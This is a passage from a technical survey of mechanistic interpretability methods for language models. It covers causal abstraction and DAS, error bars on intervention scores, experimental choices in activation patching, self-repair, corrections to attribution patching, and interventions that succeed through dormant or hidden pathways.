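This test exposes the false explanation of the three-unit network. Suppose a researcher claims that the network combines a + b from the first unit with c from the third and ignores the second. Scrubbing the first and third units doesn't reduce performance. But the second unit, which holds the full sum, now receives its value from a random input, so the network outputs that input's sum. An overly detailed hypothesis can still pass. For example, if the hypothesis is that every activation carries the entire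 input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so performance cannot fall. A good score therefore supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis permits replacements that change the activations.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, not only a rotation, as the map between activations and variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in this general form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few assumptions and with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses.

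The proof builds a suitable map φ, layer by layer. In outline, it works as follows.

1. Every input to a language model is a finite string of tokens, so the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list. The activations they produce at a given layer can be listed too. They take up a vanishing part of the space of all possible vectors.
2. Different inputs are assumed to produce different activations. An activation then identifies its input, and with it the value of every variable in any proposed algorithm. The proof chooses φ so that each single coordinate of φ(h) is enough to identify the input.
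3. Swapping one coordinate produces a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base. Together they determine what the algorithm would answer.
4. The inverse φ⁻¹ has to turn this mixture back into an activation. Since the mixture is new, the proof can choose which one. It picks an unused activation from which the rest of the network gives the algorithm's answer. One exists as long as the later layers can produce every possible answer.

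In the addition example, φ⁻¹ can send the mixture of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 7 to any activation that makes the network output 12. A different φ can send it to one that makes the network output 13, which "confirms" that the network computes b + c. The map has become a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. (The proof also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.)

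A rotation does not allow step 4. Rearranging the DAS formula gives

h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace. Once the subspace is fixed, the two recorded activations determine every patched activation, so the map cannot send each mixture wherever the algorithm needs it. The restriction rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces. If a network stores a variable in some other way, DAS may miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. This is the dilemma in their title. Linear maps may miss real structure, and unrestricted maps can find structure in anything.

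The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. Their non-linear map was a reversible neural network, meaning its input can be recovered from its output. On hierarchical equality, rotations had worked in early layers and failed in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the two equalities. The non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate in every layer, so its results no longer indicated a location. Accuracy passed 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights.

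The next test used indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of small language models. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. The non-linear map aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage of training.

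Training did not always find a map. For hierarchical equality, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map when the algorithm only stored the first object, apparently because the non-linear map was too small. In the name task, the maps generalised to new examples built from familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The maps had learned something about particular names, not a general variable for their order. Testing on new kinds of input therefore rules out some empty alignments.

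By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the performance of the same 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Sutter and colleagues took this as intuitive support for linear encoding but said they could not justify the inference formally, especially as linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already seen a milder version of the problem when they ran DAS on random networks. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but climbed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Linearity limits how much structure a map can add, but in a wide enough network even a search over rotations covers a lot of random structure. Comparing results with those from the same network before training is a sensible control for both linear and nonlinear maps.

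Researchers never settled the similar dispute over flexible probes, and Sutter and colleagues expect the same trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an algorithm, without proposing what that algorithm is. They regard alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient.

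Sun and Toneva's method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the task, then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than they resemble the other model's. If they don't, the two models count as equivalent. Sun and Toneva tested this on networks built with six known algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm and averaged 0.01 between those that sort the numbers and those that count them. This is good evidence that the method can tell algorithms apart when the algorithms are known. However, it measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into another, so it too relies on an assumption about linear structure.

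### Error bars on intervention scores

An IIA is also an estimate, because researchers rarely run every possible swap and often report a single number from a few thousand. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats the score as the average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far the sample average may be from it. This can show whether a difference between two scores is more than chance, but not whether an alignment is meaningful, since a random network with a flexible enough map could also have a narrow interval near 100 per cent.

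For n independent tests, each scored between 0 and 1, the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the sample average with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.043, so a measured IIA of 0.85 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.81 to 0.89. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,400 tests.

This formula holds only if researchers fix n in advance. In practice, they often watch the results and stop when the score looks good, which makes them more likely to report a lucky streak. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and guarantee that all the intervals contain the true value with the stated probability. The more efficient version is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. At 95 per cent confidence, it rules out a value once the gambler's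 money has grown twentyfold, which happens quickly when results vary little. For 13 attention heads from the name task in GPT-2 small, 102 tests were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 under a simpler method.

Choosing the best result from many layers or positions introduces another bias, because the best result is partly due to chance. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which widens every interval.

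The choice of which interventions to sample matters as much as the sample size. Asiaee made smaller versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, each with half of the 512 units in one layer removed, and tested whether they still responded to swaps as the original did. When each remaining unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the best of the smaller networks agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time. At a 50 per cent chance, the same network agreed only 69 per cent of the time.

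## Experimental choices that change a patching result

A patching score with a narrow confidence interval could still change a lot if the researcher corrupted the input differently, measured a different output or patched more layers at once. The narrow interval only shows that the score would barely change with a new sample of the same tests. Zhang and Nanda repeated earlier experiments with different choices and often found that different parts of the model looked important.

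### Noise or a similar word

Causal tracing corrupts the input by adding noise to the subject's embeddings. Another method swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tried both on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in the original causal tracing experiments, but with swapped subjects the peak nearly disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave more sharply localized effects than noise.

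They also looked for the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they used noise and measured probability, one head in the first layer appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by signalling that "John" occurs twice. Its attention pattern showed that the noise, which the head takes directly as input through the embedding, had largely stopped it from attending to the first "John".

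The noise disturbed later heads too. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put 58 per cent of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads attended to it as usual. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces off-distribution activations, and they recommend swapping words wherever suitable pairs exist. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than the original causal tracing experiments used.

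A swap can also miss components, depending on which words it changes. Corrupting only the second "John" changes which name is repeated, and it detected at most one of the three name mover heads. Corrupting the two names in the first clause changes the names that those heads copy, and it detected all three with almost every combination of method and score.

### Probability or logit difference

How important the last token of a subject seems in a factual prompt depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring MLP outputs across all layers for the subject's last token and for its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large as the middle tokens' by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens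 had the larger total by logit difference.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. After the second name changed, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. To be detected as harmful, a head had to lower the probability by about 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed, although both were detectable using the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability was 0.0005, too low for either head to be detected.

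Other scores have different limitations. The logarithm of the probability stops rising once the model is nearly certain of the answer. Accuracy changes only when the top-ranked token changes, so it can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to cause that switch. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with the one from the clean run, also reflects changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several scores, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately tends to lower the logit of the wrong answer favoured by the corrupted prompt, which raises the difference.

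### One layer or several

Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together because restoring any single layer has a small effect. If the layers worked independently, the joint effect would be close to the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect with this sum in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the input with noise and measuring probability, as in the original causal tracing experiments. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

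"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" offers two possible reasons why restoring a window of adjacent layers can have a larger effect than restoring a single layer. Restoring the window may prevent its layers from adding corrupted information to the residual stream, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone. Either way, a strong result for layers 13 to 17 does not show that layer 15 is the important one. The paper recommends patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are too small to detect.

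### Restoring and disrupting

Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test for sufficiency, while noising disrupts an activation in a clean run to test for necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda use pairs of components joined by OR or by AND to show that the two methods can find different components.

The earlier example of two heads that each carry "spider" to the end of the sentence about webs is an OR case, because either head is enough to produce "8". In the wool sentence, neither head carries "spider". Restoring either one brings back "8", so denoising the heads one at a time finds both. Disrupting one head in the webs sentence has no effect because the other still carries "spider", so noising one component at a time would make both heads seem unimportant.

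For AND, suppose that one head carries the animal and another carries the property being asked about. The corrupted prompt is "The colour of the animal that grows wool is", which changes both. Restoring only the animal changes the question to a spider's colour, and restoring only the property changes it to the number of legs on a sheep, so neither patch produces "8". But disrupting either head in the clean run is enough to lose the right answer.

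| How the two heads combine | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Disrupt one head in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| AND: both are needed | The answer does not return | The answer disappears |

In real models, backup heads resemble OR, and a head that needs an earlier head's output resembles AND. Noising can find an OR pair if researchers disrupt both heads together, but they first have to guess which two heads to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 possible pairs, before considering larger groups.

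Attention heads that lower the model's score for the correct answer complicate both directions of patching. A circuit that leaves them out can match or exceed the full model's score even if it also omits some helpful heads. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem. Kullback–Leibler divergence helps because it penalises scores above the full model's as well as those below it.

### How an active component can look idle

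In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

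The later layers were compensating, which is known as self-repair. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer no longer raised it. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this figure for backup heads, although part of it comes from MLP layers.

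Ablation can understate a layer's effect when later layers compensate for its removal. For example, if a layer adds 2.0 to the logit and later layers make up 1.4 after its removal, ablation shows an effect of only 0.6. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused this redundancy, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward spare capacity.

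Researchers can find some of the hidden components by removing the main ones first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each from the intact model, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after removal of the three name movers raised the figure to 94 per cent.

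### Zero, mean and resampled values

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the activation. Zero ablation is the simplest, but zero is an arbitrary value that a component may never output in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes an average over many inputs, which removes what distinguishes them but keeps what they have in common. Resampling ablation, which is the same as noising, copies the activation from another input. This is a value the component does produce, but it carries information about the other input. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation and found that, on average, it removed nearly all of a layer's direct effect, though results varied widely between individual replacements.

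Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is a for the original statement and a′ for its partner. They define the dose of a replacement value v as

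λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the original activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its original value and the partner's, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. The table shows an example with two true statements and invented activations.

| Replacement | Dose when a = 3 and a′ = 1 | Dose when a = 2.8 and a′ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −13 |
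| Mean over all statements, here 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Resampled from a statement with activation 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first column, zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, so it does more than remove the evidence that the statement is true. Mean ablation is neutral for the first pair but not for the second, and the size of the change from resampling depends on which input supplies the value. Two studies could therefore ablate the same neuron and get different results because they changed its signal by different amounts.

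Varying the dose also helped Ahmad and colleagues examine self-repair. An earlier study, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), had concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single cause. It attributed part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is a fixed response that is already present in the intact model. They first identified one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict. They then changed the dose to these main neurons and measured the contribution E of others downstream, which followed a line:

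E(λ) = b + γλ.

If the slope γ is negative, the component counteracts the main signal. Weakening that signal reduces the counteraction, and the component may even begin to support the answer. Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. The contribution of a backup that activates only when the main signal fails would instead stay flat and then rise suddenly.

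This account covers one type of question and a single answer position, with a smaller check on the name task, where seven of the ten testable heads fitted the pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured the response to larger disruptions. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model's response restored 0.97 logits of the right answer's lost lead, including 0.51 from components other than the heads known to suppress copying. Those other components contributed more after the removal, but complete removal alone cannot show whether they respond gradually or switch on all at once.

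### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching becomes expensive when researchers want to test every component. One MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, each of which needs its own patched run for every prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects from one backward pass, the computation that training uses to work out how each activation affects the output. Let M be the output score, a the component's current activation, a′ its replacement and δ = a′ − a. The estimate is

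M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the score changes as each entry of the activation changes. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the patch changes the activation by (2, 1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

Automated circuit search is one of the main uses of patching. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the information passing along one connection at a time and permanently removes the connection if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced soon afterwards, uses a gradient formula to score every connection without a separate run for each, then keeps the highest-scoring ones.

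Automation doesn't remove the problems described above. If two heads are redundant, ACDC may discard the one it tests first because the other compensates, then keep the other because nothing is left to replace it. The testing order can therefore determine which head it keeps. McGrath and colleagues warned that self-repair distorts this kind of search, though some signal usually remains because the compensation is incomplete.

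The gradient formula adds its own errors because it assumes that the score changes linearly, which fails badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their attention scores. At s = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only 0.0003. If a patch lowers s to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88, but the gradient predicts a change of only −0.003.

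Cancellation can also hide a component. Suppose a head raises the answer by 3 along one path and lowers it by 2 along another, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the first path but is −3 for the second, the estimated total is zero and the head looks irrelevant.

### Correcting the estimates

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. (Neither is the Zhang or Wang of the earlier studies.) They write the error as

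true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate corrects the leading part of the error. If M(a) = a² and a patch raises a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2 × 2 = 4. Here H is 2, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and the total is exactly 8.

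Previous corrections used the curvature of the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with this local value. For MLP neurons, correcting with the local value gave an error above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. The full-network correction needs only the product of H with δ, which takes one more backward pass.

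A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each one. Its theoretical error limit is proportional to 1/K², so using five steps makes it 25 times smaller. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

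| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The five-step correction removed more than 80 per cent of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps left it only slightly below the original. The correction helped much less on factual recall. The error after five steps was still between 32 and 64 per cent across the five models tested on that task, so the correction cannot replace exact patching there.

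Better estimates can change which heads are included in a circuit. Exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names seventh, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction moved it to 12th. Attribution patching recovered 95 per cent of the 20 heads in the reference circuit, and the corrected version recovered all of them.

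To save computation, Zhang and Wang correct only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, so a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the a² example, the score is 4/4 = 1. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the components that scored above 0.1 achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. But the score produces many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates with more than 50 per cent error, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

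Exact patches on a small sample of components can also correct the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that the errors for many components on a prompt have the same sign. They measured a representative sample exactly, added its median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components, and used the remaining computing time for exact tests of the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to test only the components with the largest estimates.

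Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. For factual recall in two Qwen models, corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent. On the name task, the same approach raised the error by 52 per cent in one of those models. Zhang and colleagues link the increase to biased sampling, since their earlier measurements came mainly from components with large estimates. An unbiased sample of exact patches is therefore useful even when a gradient method supplies most of the estimates.

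### A checklist for patching studies

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would review published experiments and develop shared guidelines. It cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results incomparable.

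They also describe an imaginary audit of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The study under review has sensible corrupted prompts and reproducible results, but scores components only by the probability of "urgent". When the auditors recompute the results with the logit difference, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or a negative one, and the main claim fails. The proposal includes an example checklist for activation patching, which Lan and colleagues expect other researchers to revise. In shortened form, it asks auditors to:

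- define the behaviour and the hypothesis;
- collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and scores;
- check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked;
- confirm that the corrupted inputs resemble normal ones and change the behaviour measurably;
- make sure that the score and the patched components match the claim;
- run the clean and corrupted baselines, then reproduce some of the patches;
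- repeat the analysis with other scores, corruptions, seeds and prompts;
- look for negative and redundant components, and record the study's limitations.

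## Interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism

A patch that passes all these checks can still produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction of an activation, as DAS does, instead of the whole activation.

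### How a patch switches on an idle direction

Suppose one part of a network has an activation with two coordinates, a and b. Coordinate a is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use b, but b is 0 on every ordinary input. The network gets its answer from a third value, s, which is also 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" and reaches the output by another path. The output is s + 2b, which equals s on ordinary inputs, and a positive output means "yes".

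A researcher now patches from a "yes" source with (a, b) = (1, 0) into a "no" target with (a, b) = (−1, 0). The patch replaces the target's component along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's.

The source minus the target is (2, 0), whose component along v is √2. Adding √2 times v, or (1, 1), to the target gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Coordinate b is now on, and the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, just as it would if v held the answer.

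| Part patched | (a, b) after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| a alone | (1, 0) | −1 |
| b alone | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both a and b | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, and neither does patching the whole activation. Patching along the diagonal does, because a differs between the two inputs and b can influence the output. In Makelov and colleagues' terms, a is "causally disconnected" and b is "dormant". Patching along a direction with weights cos θ on a and sin θ on b changes b in proportion to cos θ sin θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. DAS searches for the direction that best changes the output, so it can find this kind of mixture.

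MLP blocks contain many directions that can be part of such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity, three-quarters of the total, have no effect on the stream.

### Two cases in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small carry a signal about which name position to avoid, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use that signal. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this block's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names.

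The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. On average, the two names have equal logits at 100 per cent, and the wrong name has the higher logit above that. For the MLP block, the unread part of a direction is the part that never reaches the residual stream. For the residual stream, it is the part that does not affect where the name movers attend.

| What was patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
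|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The unread part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the example. Removing the unread part eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect in both tests. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because every earlier component's contribution at that token position has to pass through it, leaving no parallel path around the patch.

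Alternatively, the MLP block may contain two real signals that cancel each other out, and the patch may disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because of a test with random weights. They trained DAS on a randomly initialised MLP block and added the change in its output to the real block's output. This had a stronger effect than the original direction, so the effect depends more on the block's location than on anything it has learned.

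The second case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP blocks that changed the model's answers, for example, from Paris to Rome for the Eiffel Tower's location. Removing the unread part of these directions eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block had almost no effect.

This offers another explanation for why ROME can edit a fact at layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, so the edit can work by activating a dormant path.

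Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's neurons receive the signal from the stream, so some direction in their activations that has no effect on the block's output will usually correlate with the signal. The block can also write to almost any direction in the stream, including the one the later component reads.

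### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that this geometry will be common but rejected the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so even a faithful representation of a variable may have a component in those directions.

They argued that testing an explanation by removing this part can reject a correct one. Their example was the toy network above, which Makelov and colleagues had introduced in a more general form. In the toy network, a and s equal the input x, b is 0, and the output is x. Patching s from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But if a, b and s are treated as one activation vector, the s direction (0, 0, 1) has an unread part. Removing that part leaves (0,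 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change.

That figure depends on how the remaining direction is scaled. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to unit length, and doing so here brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test in this network, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions. The test does expose the misleading diagonal when the activation includes only a and b, because removing a leaves only b, which has no effect. The test therefore relies on treating the MLP block as separate from the path that carries s. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it by arguing that attention heads and MLP blocks tend to do different kinds of work.

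Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from real models weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer to the predicted name only 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. They would treat such a low IIA as a failure to find the variable. Removing a large share of the logit difference can also mean very little if the difference was small to begin with. Lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing 46.7 per cent of the logit difference is still a lot for one component, since three such components together could change the answer.

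Wu and colleagues objected that each direction in the factual recall experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. DAS then only has to find a direction that makes the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on new ones.

Given these criticisms, a careful researcher would have avoided both sets of MLP directions. Wu and colleagues reproduced the successful result in the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70 per cent. But neither paper measured how often a high IIA comes from a pathway that the model does not normally use.

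### Leaving the natural distribution

The patched activation (0, 1) in the two-coordinate example is off-distribution, because b is never 1 on an ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions often produce such activations. If the natural activations for one answer fill a disc of radius r, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the farthest natural activation. The paper proves that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid this problem for every swap.

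The paper also measured how far interventions move activations from their natural distribution in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested Boundless DAS, mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two groups' average activations) and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. With all three, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

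Such a departure can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, a change δ with Wδ = 0 does not affect that layer's result. A change in the size of a value is also harmless if later layers use only its sign.

The paper calls a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. One of its examples is a small network that outputs class A whenever the sum of three hidden units is positive. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. This unit is 0 on all four natural inputs, which are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Mean-difference patching adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to a class B input. The first class B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the third unit is 0.5 and the other two are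 0. The network now outputs A, as intended, but only because of the third unit, which does not contribute to that output on natural class A inputs.

A hidden pathway can also cause side effects that the original experiment doesn't detect. In an extension of the example, the network normally chooses a third class, C, only when a separate context value exceeds 1. After the patch, a value of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this change.

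An intervention that works through an unusual route may be acceptable for showing that a direction can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally computes the answer.

As a partial remedy, the paper adds a "counterfactual latent" loss to DAS training. For each patched activation ĥ, it averages natural activations that have the variable values ĥ is supposed to have. With this average written as h\*, the loss is

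L = ½‖ĥ − h\*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h\*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss falls as ĥ approaches h\*. In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small weight on this loss brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On an artificial ten-class task, a version applied only to the relevant directions reduced the departure from 0.032 to 0.007 and helped the alignment transfer to new classes. But the loss penalises harmless and pernicious departures alike, and the paper offers no general way to tell them apart.

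### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers usually cannot check a method for detecting hidden pathways, because they don't know which interventions used one. Liu and Chen avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two tasks were choosing "are" or "is" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that".

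Each planted unit reads the input to a later MLP block, x, along a direction u and computes

ReLU(u · x − t).

Liu and Chen set the threshold t slightly above the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that value were 4.0 and t were 4.2, the unit would stay at 0 on every prompt and respond only when an intervention pushed u · x above 4.2. The model's ordinary answers therefore don't change. Each configuration had 24 such units, some of which pushed towards the answer a researcher would expect and others in random directions.

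The pathways fall into four families. In the "silent" family, the new units write directly to the output. In the "hijack" family, they drive one existing neuron, and in the "distributed" family they drive 64. In the "in-range" family, they drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

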